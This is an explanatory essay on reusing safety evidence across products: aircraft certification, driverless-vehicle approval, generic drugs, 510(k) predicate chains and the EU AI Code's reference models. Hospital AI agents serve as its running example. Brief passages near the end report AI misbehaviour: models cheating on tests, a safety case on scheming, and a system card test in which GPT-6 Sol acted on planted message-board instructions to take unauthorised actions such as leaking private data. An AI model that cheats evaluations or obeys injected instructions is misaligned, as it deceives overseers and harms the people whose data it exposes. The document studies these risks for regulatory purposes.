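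MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two sensors for measuring the angle of the airflow. In October 2018, a false reading made it push the nose of a Lion Air flight down repeatedly until the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea. The same failure brought down an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

Several official investigations examined how this software passed certification. One, by the US National Transportation Safety Board, found in September 2019 that Boeing had assumed pilots would recognise an unwanted MCAS movement as a runaway stabiliser, a known fault, and quickly follow the existing procedure. Boeing had tested this assumption in a simulator by moving the stabiliser, but did not simulate the sensor failure that could cause the movement. In the accidents, that failure also made the control column shake and set off other warnings, and the crews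 did not react as Boeing had assumed.

A panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities reported a month later that the certification documents contained no evaluation of MCAS as a complete function. It also found that the process for changed products did not adequately cover how a change interacts with the rest of the aircraft and with the crew. The panel recommended evaluating every change in the context of the whole aircraft.

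The software had also changed during certification. Boeing first designed MCAS for unusual manoeuvres at high speed, then extended it to low speeds and let it move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees at a time, instead of 0.6. In 2020 the inspector general of the US Department of Transportation found that Boeing had not submitted certification documents detailing this change. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers said they did not.

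The most damaging evidence about the incentives came from a US House committee, also in 2020. It published minutes from 2013 in which Boeing employees worried that calling MCAS a new function could mean more certification work and pilot training, and proposed describing it outside the company as an addition to an existing system. The committee also found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an MCAS failure in a simulator and had considered the result catastrophic, and that Boeing had not told the FAA. The FAA had also let Boeing keep cockpit alerts that did not meet newer requirements, under the exception for impractical rules.

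The 737 MAX probably deserved much of the credit it got for its similarity to the older 737. A new aircraft with a single sensor and the same untested assumption about pilots might also have been certified, and Indonesian investigators also blamed a badly calibrated sensor, poor maintenance and the crew's handling of the emergency. But the older design's good record isn't evidence about a hazard that design didn't have. Giving a maker credit for whatever is unchanged also gives it a reason to describe new things as old, and gives reviewers a reason to examine other parts instead.

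Congress then ordered a review of the rule. An advisory committee delivered its latest proposals in July 2026, in the FAA's *Changed Product Rule (CPR) Aviation Rulemaking Committee (ARC) Addendum to Final Report* (2026). It wants the FAA to decide whether an aircraft needs a new certificate by comparing the finished product with a "reference type design", so that the FAA can't miss a long series of modest changes. It also proposes a method for rechecking the affected areas until the list is complete. An international group of regulators had objected to an earlier draft definition, partly because fewer changes might have counted as significant under it. In August 2026 the rule still had the exceptions that applied to the MAX.

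### Accepting another country's certificate

An airliner flies in many countries, and few of their authorities could repeat all the tests. The FAA can issue its own type certificate for a foreign aircraft if the United States has an agreement with the country responsible for the design and that country's authority certifies that it has examined and tested the aircraft. The aircraft must meet either American requirements or that country's requirements plus any the FAA adds to reach the same level of safety.

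An agreement between the United States and the European Union has worked along these lines since 2011. For routine approvals, the second authority does little or no technical review. For new or unusual designs, it selects the items that matter most for safety and reviews those itself.

When one authority accepts another's certificate, both are judging the same design. The second authority doesn't have to judge whether two products are alike, but it must trust the first authority's work, and it inherits any mistakes. After the second Boeing 737 MAX crash, China and the EU grounded the aircraft before the FAA did. The EU's aviation safety agency carried out its own review and test flights, and cleared the MAX in January 2021, two months after the FAA.

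For hospital agents, a similar agreement would let a regulator in one country use another country's tests of A's agent, as long as the agent was the same in both. It would not let either regulator count those tests as evidence about B's agent.

### Driverless vehicles

Vehicle regulators have begun to apply type approval to driving software. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which the Commission amended in March 2026, two vehicles belong to the same type if they don't differ in essential aspects of the driving system's design or in vehicle features that significantly affect how the system performs. A van with worse brakes could therefore be a different type even if it runs the same software. The manufacturer assigns an identification number to the software relevant to the approval. Member states can still regulate where and how the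 vehicles operate, so approval alone doesn't allow them to drive everywhere in the EU.

In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted global rules for driverless vehicles. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), a system must drive at least as well as a competent human. Manufacturers must show this with simulations, track tests and trials on real roads, and then monitor the vehicles in use.

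Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that the forum put these requirements into two documents with different legal effects. The first is a UN Regulation under a 1958 treaty whose members include the EU, Japan and South Korea. Countries that apply the regulation recognise each other's approvals, so a manufacturer approved in Japan would not need a second approval in Germany. The second is a template under a 1998 treaty that also includes the United States, China and Canada, and each country decides whether to turn it into national law. An approval in Japan therefore has no automatic effect in the United States. The United States had no federal safety rule for these systems in May 2026 and is now updating its voluntary guidance.

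UN News expected the rules to be in force within about a month, but the binding regulation had still not taken effect in early December. A United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July gave countries six months to object, and the regulation fails only if more than a fifth of them do. It can therefore take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest.

The new rules depend more on the manufacturer's safety management, its written safety argument and later monitoring than on tests with a fixed pass mark, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a summary by a site that tracks vehicle regulation. This makes mutual recognition harder, because two authorities may well disagree about whether the same safety argument is convincing, whereas two laboratories measuring the same brakes should get similar stopping distances. Switzerland asked whether a provision on the competence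 of approval authorities also applied to those that only receive approvals, and Britain answered that it covered only those that grant them. A country could therefore have to accept the judgement of one with more expertise than it has, or with less.

Regulators are also discussing whether to approve a driving system separately from the vehicle, as they already do with tyres and lights. According to a British paper from October 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, this would avoid assessing the same system again for every car it goes into. The paper also describes likely difficulties in splitting the requirements between supplier and carmaker, getting suppliers to share information, and deciding who is legally responsible.

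### What would count as the same AI system

A developer who wanted a type certificate for an AI agent would have to specify what the certificate covers. Specifying the training recipe wouldn't be enough. A factory can build nearly identical aircraft from the same drawings, but Chang and colleagues found that repeating a pretraining run doesn't reproduce the same model.

The final weights are a better choice. Anyone can copy them exactly, and a short digital fingerprint shows whether two files are identical. No aircraft factory can guarantee copies that exact. But an agent's behaviour also depends on its safeguards, its tools, its system prompt (the standing instructions the model gets with every task) and its scaffolding (the software that passes tasks to the model and carries out its actions). The type would have to include all of these. For the hospital's agent, changes to each part might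 be classified like this.

| Part | Probably minor | Probably major |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Moving the same file to another data centre | Any further training |
| Safeguards | Recording blocked orders in more detail | Letting the agent override the permission check |
| System prompt | Correcting the clinic's phone number | Telling the agent to disturb nurses less often |
| Tools | A new colour scheme for the appointment calendar | Write access to the pharmacy's database |
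| Scaffolding | Storing logs for longer | Letting the agent try again after a refusal |

Changes to the system prompt are hard to classify as minor or major. A single sentence can change what an agent does with thousands of requests, and nobody can reliably tell from reading it how large the effect will be. The developer would need to run tests to find out whether the change is minor.

Frequent changes are a bigger problem. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that aircraft makers freeze their software after certification, while AI systems keep changing through retraining, new data and new tools. They argue that such changes "invalidate static evidence". Often the company selling a product can't control these changes, because another firm maintains the underlying model and may update it without notice. Lee and colleagues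 want developers to have a safety case (a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use) and revise it with each version.

"Invalidate" is too strong as a general rule, because the old version's record is still evidence about the new one. Partial pooling can weight that record by how much earlier updates changed the failure rate. But AI developers mostly can't use aviation's exception for unaffected areas. An engineer can explain why a new galley doesn't weaken the wing, whereas further training can change any of a model's weights, and nobody can yet list the behaviour it leaves unchanged. The exception works better for separate software such as the permission check, provided the new model doesn't bypass it.

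All this affects how much A's clean year shows about its safety, even before anyone compares A with B. Suppose A replaced its model every month. Each of the twelve versions then handled about 8,300 of the 100,000 tasks, so the latest version's record only rules out failure rates above about 3 in 8,300, instead of 3 in 100,000. The hospital should therefore ask A for a list of dated changes along with the safety record.

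B builds on weights that a third company published, so its position is similar to that of the firm with the cargo door. A safety case for the base model would help B, which could then add evidence about its own changes. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examines the same need using a fictional robotics company that wants an AI agent to write code for robots working alongside people. It concludes that customers would benefit from such component safety cases, but that developers of the most advanced models don't currently make them available. Its trial used a published Google DeepMind safety case about scheming, in which an AI secretly pursues its own aims.

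A component safety case would have to identify the exact configuration it covers, including the weights and any filters switched on during testing. A product name isn't enough if the developer can change the model behind it. Because B's further training may affect the whole model, B would get much less credit for the original model's safety evidence than the cargo-door firm gets for the evidence on the wings.

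### Approving changes in advance

Since December 2022, American medical device law has let the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan along with a device, so that the company can update the device without a new application each time. Under the FDA's guidance for AI devices, finalised in December 2024, the plan should describe the changes the company intends to make and how it will collect data, retrain, test and release each update, including the results an update must achieve. It should also assess the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together. The company can then release any update that follows the plan and meets its criteria, but it can't use the plan to release one that doesn't.

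A could use such a plan to retrain its agent every quarter on new referral letters. Each version might have to handle 3,000 stored requests without a serious failure. Passing would rule out failure rates above 1 in 1,000, which is far weaker evidence than A's original 100,000 tasks provided. A larger test is practical because a computer can run stored requests overnight, but someone still has to judge the answers, and A must keep the requests out of the training data. The plan should also compare each version with the one the FDA first approved. If A compared it only with the previous quarter's version, small losses could accumulate, as they do with aircraft.

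By law, a rival that seeks clearance by comparing its device with one that has such a plan must use the version from before any of the planned changes. The later versions may be better, but the FDA hasn't reviewed them individually.

Advance approval suits changes that a company can describe beforehand, such as retraining on scans from a new brand of scanner, but it suits general-purpose models less well. If A's agent runs on another firm's model and that firm replaces the model, A couldn't have described the replacement in its plan, because it didn't know what the new model would be able to do. A would have to keep the old model running until it had tested the new one, so it would need a supplier contract that guarantees access to the old version.

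## Approval by comparison with a rival's product: generic drugs and medical devices

An aircraft maker can use a rival's certification only by licensing the rival's design. A generic drug maker can rely on the original drug's clinical trials without repeating them, even though a competitor usually ran and paid for them. American medical device makers can also bring a product to market by comparing it with a competitor's, but the standard for similarity is much looser.

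### Generic drugs

A generic drug must contain the same active ingredient as the original, and its maker must normally show that the two are bioequivalent, meaning that the body absorbs about the same amount of the ingredient from each at about the same rate.

The FDA's *Bioequivalence Studies With Pharmacokinetic Endpoints for Drugs Submitted Under an ANDA* (2026) describes the usual study for an ANDA, the shortened application for a generic drug. Healthy adults take one dose of each product in random order, with a long enough gap for the first dose to leave the body. Researchers take 12 to 18 blood samples per dose and plot the drug's concentration over time. The area under the curve measures total exposure, and the curve's peak depends partly on how fast the drug enters the blood.

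For each of these two measures, the researchers divide the generic's average by the original's. The 90% confidence interval for that ratio usually has to lie entirely between 80% and 125%. The FDA's older *Guidance for Industry* on the statistics explains that the averages are geometric means, so the limits are reciprocals (4/5 and 5/4).

The drug content of the two batches in the study should differ by no more than 5%, although people sometimes think the 80–125% limits let a generic contain 20% less of the drug. The limits also apply to the whole interval. If 24 volunteers take a drug whose absorption varies by about 20% between doses in the same person, the interval extends about 10% either side of the measured ratio, so the generic passes only if that ratio is between about 88% and 113%.

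Most drugs reach their targets through the bloodstream, which is a bottleneck in Steel's sense. If the same molecule reaches the blood in the same amounts at the same speed, it should have the same effects, including side effects that nobody has discovered yet. This is why a generic drug can be tested in two dozen healthy people, even though that test alone can't show that the drug treats a disease or never causes liver failure. Matching blood concentrations would have shown very little about the JAK inhibitors, because they are different molecules.

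The FDA's rules address several of the gaps in this argument. Inactive ingredients can affect how a tablet dissolves, so two products that match in ordinary volunteers might not match in patients who take drugs to reduce stomach acid. The FDA generally wants an extra study if this is a realistic risk. Many products also need a test after a fatty meal of 900 to 1,000 calories. For drugs where a small difference in concentration can be life-threatening, volunteers take each product twice so researchers can also compare how much absorption varies from dose to dose. The FDA's *Statistical Approaches to Establishing Bioequivalence* (2026) covers these drugs and highly variable ones separately. Companies must also submit their failed studies of the same formulation, which makes it harder to keep trying until one passes by luck.

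The FDA chooses the comparator, usually the original drug, so the tenth generic has to match the same product as the first. Two generics can still differ. If one gives 92% of the original's exposure and another gives 110%, switching from the lower to the higher raises a patient's exposure by about 20%.

### Substantial equivalence for medical devices

Section 510(k) of the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act requires many medical device makers to notify the FDA at least 90 days before they start selling a device. The FDA clears the device if it is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on the market. The predicate can be a device sold before 28 May 1976, when Congress set up the current system, or one that the FDA has moved out of the highest risk class. It can also be a device that the FDA cleared through 510(k).

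The FDA's *The 510(k) Program* (2014) sets out the questions its reviewers ask:

1. Is the predicate legally marketed?
2. Do the two devices have the same intended use?
3. Do they have the same technological characteristics, such as materials, design and energy source? If so, the FDA clears the new device.
4. If not, do the differences raise different questions of safety and effectiveness? If so, the device fails.
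5. If they don't, do acceptable tests show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate?

A knee implant with a new coating reaches the fifth question because, as with any coated knee implant, the issues are whether the body tolerates the coating and whether the implant stays in place. A laser for dissecting embryos fails at the fourth question if its predicate is a mechanical tool, because the laser's heat might harm the embryo. Its maker must then use either De Novo review, which is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk, or premarket approval, which is for high-risk devices and requires independent evidence that the device is safe and effective.

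| | Generic drug | Device cleared under 510(k) |
|---|---|---|
| What has to be the same | Active ingredient | Intended use |
| What can differ | Mainly inactive ingredients and manufacturing | Materials, design and energy source, unless they raise different safety questions |
| Usual evidence | Concentration in volunteers' blood | Laboratory tests chosen for that kind of device |
| Comparator | Chosen by the FDA, normally the original drug | Proposed by the company, often a recently cleared device |

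The FDA reported in 2014 that its main device office asked for clinical data in less than 10% of submissions. By law, when the technology differs, the agency may request only the minimum information needed to decide whether the devices are equivalent.

If hospital agents went through this process, B could name A's agent as its predicate. Both renew prescriptions, so they would probably have the same intended use. The FDA would then have to decide whether, for example, write access to the pharmacy's database raises a different safety question. But no measurement would show that the two agents are equivalent, as blood samples can for two tablets. B would have to compare them on tests, which cover only the failures somebody thought of.

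### How a chain of comparisons drifts

Suppose each new implant is allowed to fail up to 5% more often than its predicate, the earlier device it is compared with. If every company uses the full allowance, the implant ten steps along the chain fails 1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63 times as often as the original. If every company had to compare its implant with the original instead, that implant could fail at most 5% more often.

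A trial would be unlikely to detect the rise in failures at any single step. If the original fails in 2% of patients, a trial needs about 315,000 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 2.1%. Comparing the tenth implant directly with the original would need only about 2,500 patients in each group, but by then the original may no longer be on sale.

The 63% is a worst case. If each change were equally likely to raise or lower the failure rate by 5%, the tenth implant would typically be within about 16% of the original. Engineers also fix faults. Drift is most worrying where something pushes every change in the same direction, such as pressure to use cheaper materials or, for hospital agents, to interrupt nurses less often.

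Devices can also drift in their materials and purpose. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* describes how each successive clearance can allow a small change in the materials, the power source or the part of the body where the device is used. This drift is harder to express as a percentage, since the last device may have hazards that the first did not.

### Hip implants and surgical mesh

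In a metal-on-metal hip implant, a metal ball turns in a metal cup, and wear can release particles that damage the surrounding tissue. DePuy recalled one of these implants, the ASR, in 2010, after British registry data showed that about one patient in eight needed another operation within five years. In *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant*, Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013) traced the ASR's predicates (the earlier devices it was compared with for clearance), their predicates and so on, and found 95 different devices. They wrote that many of these had never been assessed for safety and effectiveness, and that some had gone out of use after poor results.

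The ASR's family tree of 95 devices doesn't prove that the chain of predicates caused its failure. Ardaugh and colleagues picked the ASR because it had failed, and plenty of good implants may have just as many ancestors. The stronger criticism is that comparison with predicates didn't require a trial in patients, which might have revealed the problem. In May 2011, the FDA ordered the makers of metal-on-metal hips to study them after sale, according to the Pew Charitable Trusts' *Delays and Difficulties in Assessing Metal-on-Metal Hip Implants* (2012). In 2016, the agency started requiring premarket approval for metal-on-metal total hip replacements.

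Surgical meshes have similar family trees. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* looked at the 11 meshes with more than 100 descendants each. One of them, on sale since before 1976, had 183. The FDA's public files contained no clinical data for any of the 11. Some companies may have had unpublished data, but surgeons had no way to check.

### Whether recalls run in families

In *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations*, Kadakia and colleagues (2023) studied 156 devices recalled between 2017 and 2021 under Class I, the most serious category, for faults likely to cause grave harm or death. They identified predicates for 127 of the devices, and 56 of those 127 (44%) had a predicate with a Class I recall of its own. In the next generation, devices whose predicate had a Class I recall were 6.4 times as likely to have one themselves as devices with matched predicates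 that had none (95% interval 3.6 to 11.4).

*Association between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices* (Everhart et al., 2023) used a much larger sample, the 35,176 devices that the FDA cleared from 2003 to 2018 and for which data were available. Companies had recalled 11.4% of them by the end of 2020, counting less serious Class II recalls. The probability of recall was 9.3 percentage points higher (2.8 to 15.8) for devices whose predicates had three or more ongoing recalls than for those whose predicates had none. That is a large difference, but fewer than 1% of devices had such predicates.

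Everhart and colleagues also found slightly fewer recalls among devices whose newest predicate was older. This fits the idea that a predicate with a longer record is a better guide to a new device's safety, though older predicates may also be more common for simple products.

Neither study shows that devices inherit faults from their predicates. Some kinds of device are riskier than others, and an infusion pump's predicate is usually another infusion pump, so both could be recalled without one inheriting a fault from the other. An industry expert quoted by RAPS (2023), a society of regulatory professionals, objected that a recall can also result from a later change to the predicate, in which case it isn't evidence against the design the FDA cleared. That is a good reason not to ban every recalled predicate automatically. But a sixfold difference in risk is still a reason for reviewers to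 look more closely, even if they don't know its cause.

### What AI-enabled devices use as predicates

Nearly all AI-enabled medical devices in the United States have been cleared through 510(k). *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* counted 691 devices cleared up to 2023, of which 668 went through 510(k) and only six reported a randomised trial.

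*Beyond the Black Box* (Youssef, Fronk and colleagues, 2024) traced the predicates of 98 programs that help radiologists find, diagnose or prioritise abnormalities in scans. For 73 programs, the chain of predicates showed no apparent mismatch in function. The other 25 chains went back to two products, one for breast lesions and one for bone fractures, and some switched from one condition to another along the way. A program that finds breast lesions on mammograms used the fracture detector as its predicate, then became the most common predicate for later breast programs. A program for collapsed lungs used a different fracture detector, and one for coronary artery disease used a breast ultrasound program.

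These comparisons may fit the legal definition, as Youssef and colleagues accept, because the FDA can define an intended use broadly. But one program's good record at detecting broken wrists is almost no evidence that another can detect breast cancer. The predicate determined what the company had to show, but if the breast program was safe to clear, the evidence must have come from testing that program on mammograms.

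In *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) examined the 159 such devices that the FDA cleared under 510(k) in 2024. They found 141 different main predicates, of which 50 (about 35%) did not use machine learning. Comparison with a conventional predicate can be reasonable if both products measure the same thing, such as the volume of a heart chamber. But conventional software can't provide evidence about faults that come from training, such as poor results for patients unlike those in the training data.

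The median predicate was only 2.2 years old. At that pace, a chain would reach ten steps in 22 years, and each device would have only a short record before others relied on it. Outsiders also can't easily check for drift, because only 49 of the 168 AI-enabled devices authorised in 2024 had public summaries that gave both sensitivity (the share of real cases a device finds) and specificity (the share of healthy people it correctly clears).

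There have been few recalls so far. *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices* (2023), which studied clearances from 2019 to 2021, also found that tasks often changed along the chains of comparison in radiology, but it found only a few recalls that might have involved the AI. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* found that recalls were uncommon, that most came soon after clearance, and that most involved products without clinical validation.

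### The case for keeping the route

The main argument for 510(k) is that it is fast and relatively cheap. Among the AI-enabled devices of 2024, the median 510(k) review took 151 days, compared with 372 for De Novo. A company that improves a thermometer shouldn't have to run a trial, and requiring one might make patients wait longer for the better thermometer. In Medical Xpress' *Certain 510(k) medical device characteristics are associated with recalls* (2023), Pinar Karaca-Mandic, one of Everhart's co-authors, defends the route because it "energizes innovation and competition", though she also wants more guidance from regulators.

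Serious recalls are also rare for many kinds of device. Dhawan, Boric and colleagues (2026), in *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices*, found that 11 of 3,194 devices (0.3%) had Class I recalls. Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021), in *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices*, compared the two main routes across 28,556 devices. Devices with premarket approval were recalled at 2.7 times the rate of 510(k) devices, and had 7.3 times the rate of high-risk recalls.

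Premarket approval covers products such as pacemakers and heart valves, where a fault is more dangerous to begin with, so the difference in recall rates doesn't mean that premarket approval makes devices less safe. The low rate for 510(k) devices is also weak evidence that the comparison works, since most of them would be fairly safe under any system. Recalls also reflect only the problems that somebody noticed.

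Critics have proposed both narrow and sweeping changes to 510(k). In 2011 a committee of the US Institute of Medicine recommended replacing it altogether, which Congress has not done. Rita Redberg, a co-author of the hip study, told her university, UCSF (2013), that high-risk devices should go through randomised trials. Kadakia's co-author Joseph Ross wants to stop companies from using recalled devices as predicates, which he says would take an act of Congress, according to Medical Xpress (2023). The law currently excludes a device as a predicate if the FDA took it off the market or a court found it adulterated or misbranded, but not if the company only recalled it. Another proposal, from the study of early AI recalls, is to make clearances expire unless the company supplies confirming data.

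The FDA has made smaller changes. In draft guidance from 2023, it advised companies to avoid predicates with unresolved safety problems or design-related recalls. Since 2019, it has let makers of some well-understood devices show that a device meets published performance criteria instead of testing it side by side with a predicate. The second change seems more useful against drift, because the criteria stay the same when one company's product is slightly worse than the last.

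### When comparison can replace new trials

Comparison works for generics because something measurable largely determines their safety, and every volunteer provides a reading of it. Comparing rare failures directly is far harder. Suppose a regulator wanted the 90% interval for the ratio of agent B's failure rate to agent A's to lie between 80% and 125%. Even if the two observed rates were identical, each agent would need about 109 failures, which would take 2.2 million tasks each at a rate of 1 failure in 20,000. Comparing a behaviour that shows up in 10% of test runs, as cheating does in some models, would take only about 1,000 runs per agent. But nobody has shown that two agents that cheat equally often harm patients equally often.

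The comparator also has to stay the same, and somebody must have tested it directly. Many of the 1976 devices had stayed the same but had never been tested directly. AI developers can store a model's weights and run the old version again years later, whereas a hip maker may struggle to find an implant from 1975. The regulator could require A to keep the exact version that went through the trials, along with its tools and safeguards, and compare every later agent with it on new test cases. The European Union's Code of Practice for AI has a related idea, the safe reference model. A fixed comparator eventually becomes too easy to match, so the regulator should replace it from time to time, but only with an agent that has been through full trials.

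If companies must use newer products as comparators, the regulator can limit the number of steps. Suppose the regulator will accept at most 10% more failures than the agent in the original trials had, and each comparison allows 5% more. B's agent can then rely on A's, but a third company's agent can't rely on B's, because two steps would allow 10.25% more failures. The chain should stop earlier if the task changes. An agent that books appointments is a poor comparator for one that renews prescriptions, even if it went through the original trials.

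## When AI rules and company policies let a developer point to another model

European rules let an AI developer skip part of the safety work on a new model if that model closely resembles one whose risk is already acceptable. The rules are in Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (July 2025). Companies can sign it as a way of complying with the EU's AI Act. The chapter covers only the most advanced general-purpose models. *The EU Code of Practice* (Campos, 2025), a talk by the founder of the risk management organisation SaferAI, puts the threshold at 10²⁵ arithmetic operations used in training. By the time of the talk, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI had signed, but Meta had not.

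The chapter covers systemic risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm. Developers must always assess four: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, help with major cyberattacks, manipulation of many people or of powerful ones, and loss of human control over a model. If A and B had each trained a model of this size, the rule would apply to those models and these risks, but the hospital would learn nothing from it about wrongly renewed prescriptions.

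### What makes a safe reference model

Before releasing a model, a developer normally carries out a full assessment. The developer identifies the risks, tests the model, estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, and decides whether the risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the developer adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. The developer also sends a report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

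A model can serve as a safe reference model for a particular risk on three conditions:

1. It was on the market before the Code came out, or it has completed the full assessment with an acceptable result and the AI Office has its report.
2. The developer that wants to use it as a reference can see enough of its architecture, capabilities, tendencies, tools and safeguards.
3. There are no other reasonable grounds to think that its risk is unacceptable.

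The first condition exempts older models from the Code's assessment, much as American law accepts medical devices from before 1976 as predicates. The preface on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models at the time, and all three could qualify this way. Models have improved so much since then that this route is probably now useful only for small, cheap models.

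The second condition is the main barrier to using a rival's model. The Code presumes that a developer can see enough of its own models, and of any model for which it has all the information needed to do the full assessment itself, including the weights. Because this is only a presumption, B could argue that it knows enough about A's closed model, but it would struggle to show this from a public report and a paid account. Published weights may not be enough either, since the assessment also draws on information about training methods and safeguards.

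So B could use an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) if its maker documented it thoroughly. B could also use A's closed model if A handed over the weights and the files, but few companies would do that for a competitor. In most cases, a developer will compare a new model with one of its own. That removes the problem of secrecy, but one developer's models can still differ a lot, as Google's did in Gray Swan's cheating tests.

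METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) quotes Commission guidelines under which everything a provider develops from one large pretraining run counts as the same model. If further post-training materially changes what that model can do, the developer has to update its report. But for comparisons with a reference model, the Code treats each version separately. That seems right, because Chang and colleagues found that even the order of the post-training examples changes how often jailbreaks succeed.

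### What the new model must show

The new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" for a risk if it passes three further tests. For the first, the developer must work out how the model could cause the harm, and must not foresee any scenario that differs materially from those for the reference model. A model that can operate laboratory robots would probably fail this test for biological weapons if the reference model could only write text.

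The new model must also score no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin of error, on all relevant lightweight benchmarks, which are quick and mostly automated. The developer may disregard a small increase in capability if it doesn't materially increase the risk. The benchmarks must be at least state of the art, so a developer can't rely on an old test on which every model gets full marks.

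Finally, there must be no known difference between the models that could foreseeably and materially increase the risk, and no other reasonable grounds to expect such an increase. If a developer removed a filter that had stopped the reference model from answering dangerous biology questions, the new model would fail this condition even if the two models had identical scores.

The developer must allow a safety margin wide enough to cover measurement errors and missing information. The margin applies to the benchmark scores, the known differences between the models, and the developer's visibility into the reference model. The Code doesn't specify how wide it should be, but the developer can roughly estimate it for benchmark scores. Suppose both models answer half of a 300-question benchmark correctly. The standard error of each score is 2.9 percentage points, and the standard error of the difference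 between them is about 4.1 points if the errors are independent. To be 95% confident that the new model is no better than the reference, the developer would need it to score about 7 points lower.

The tolerance for error, by contrast, makes the test easier to pass. If two equally capable models take ten independent benchmarks, the new one has only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of scoring no higher than the other on all ten. Without some tolerance, nearly every equally capable model would fail. A developer that sets a generous tolerance and a thin safety margin can therefore pass a model that a stricter developer would fail on the same scores. The AI Office could prevent this by publishing numbers for both the tolerance and the margin.

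### The duties that fall away

| Duty | What the developer normally does | When the duty falls away |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluation before release | Has qualified independent evaluators test the model | For each risk on which the model is similarly safe or safer |
| Outside access after release | Gives independent evaluators free access to the model, its reasoning and a version with the fewest safeguards | For each risk on which the model is similarly safe or safer |
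| Six-monthly reports | Sends the AI Office an updated report on its most capable models | Only if the model is similarly safe or safer for every identified risk |
| Summary of the model report | Publishes it if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk | If the model is similarly safe or safer |
| Summary of the safety framework | Publishes it if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk | Only if all the developer's models are similarly safe or safer |

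Under the last row, a company that trails the leaders might never have to publish even a summary of how it manages risk if it only releases models that are no more dangerous than a rival's well-documented open-weight model.

The developer still has to identify risks, run evaluations, decide whether the risk is acceptable and track serious incidents. It also has to send the AI Office a model report that explains how both models meet their conditions. So the AI Office can check the comparison, but independent evaluators and the public may never see it.

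A reference model can lose its status, for example if someone discovers that it can help with a kind of attack that nobody had tested for. A developer that relied on it then has six months to find another suitable reference model or complete everything it skipped. During that time, the developer must still withdraw or restrict its own model if the risk is unacceptable. But if the new evidence leaves it unclear whether the risk is acceptable, the model can stay on the market for those six months without the outside tests that could settle the question.

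Under the Code, evidence of harm from one developer's model applies to another's more readily than evidence of safety does, as is the case between drug companies. A serious incident with a "similar model" can oblige a developer to update its own report. A model counts as similar if its capabilities, tendencies and tools seem materially the same, based on the information the developer has, public or private. B therefore can't ignore an accident with A's model just because it has never seen A's weights, although it would need something close to the weights to use A's clean record as evidence for its own model.

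### Whether the standard can drift

If a model exempted under the Code could itself become a reference model, small differences could add up from one model to the next, as they do along chains of predicates for medical devices.

The wording suggests that an exempted model can't be a reference model. A model released since the Code came out must have completed the full assessment to be a reference model. Under the six-month rule, a developer whose reference model loses its status must complete "all previously exempted and/or reduced parts" of that assessment, which implies that an exempted model hasn't completed it. A developer could reply that the full assessment consists of four steps (identifying risks, analysing them, judging whether they are acceptable and adding safeguards) and that an exempted model goes through all four, just with less work. The chapter doesn't expressly rule this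 out. But signatories must interpret the Code in light of its purpose of assessing and reducing systemic risk, which favours the stricter reading.

The two readings can allow very different scores. Suppose the reference model scores 40% on a test of biological knowledge, and the developer treats an increase of 2 percentage points as harmless. If every exempted model can become the next reference, the fifth new model could score 50% and still be exempt. On the stricter reading, the developer has to compare all five with the original, so the limit for an exemption stays at 42%.

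The standard can still rise under the stricter reading, because the developer can fully assess a more capable model and use it as the reference from then on. This is less worrying, since someone has tested the new reference model directly.

### Arguments for and against the rule

Campos explains the purpose with Anthropic's three sizes of model. If a company trains Opus, Sonnet and Haiku together, shows that Opus (the largest) is safe, and puts similar safeguards on the other two, most of its effort should go into Opus. This makes sense if the danger comes from capability, because a model that knows less about viruses than Opus is unlikely to be more useful to someone who wants to make a virus.

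Testing everything would also take a lot of evaluators' time, which is in short supply. Under the Code, evaluators should get enough time to do the work properly, with 20 working days given as suitable for most methods. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists eight recent system cards and updates, three labelled addenda. If every minor update needed a month of outside testing for each of four risks, evaluators would have less time for the models most likely to do something new.

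The rule works less well for risks that depend on how a model behaves. The condition about scores makes sense only for tests on which a higher score means more danger, and a weaker model can behave worse. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which models doing a browsing task could come across a message board with instructions to act improperly, for example by disclosing private information. In the runs where a model found the board, GPT-6 Astra never took the specified unauthorised action, while GPT-6 Sol did so in 11%. Sol is well behind Astra at finding and exploiting software flaws, so it would have seemed the safer of the two on capability scores alone. GPT-6 Luna, which is weaker still, never took the unauthorised action either.

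OpenAI knew about Sol's behaviour because it had run the test. The Code's third condition covers only known differences between models, so a developer that runs fewer behavioural tests will know of fewer differences and can more easily claim an exemption. The duty to evaluate the new model limits this, but the exemption also removes the outside evaluators most likely to find a difference the developer missed.

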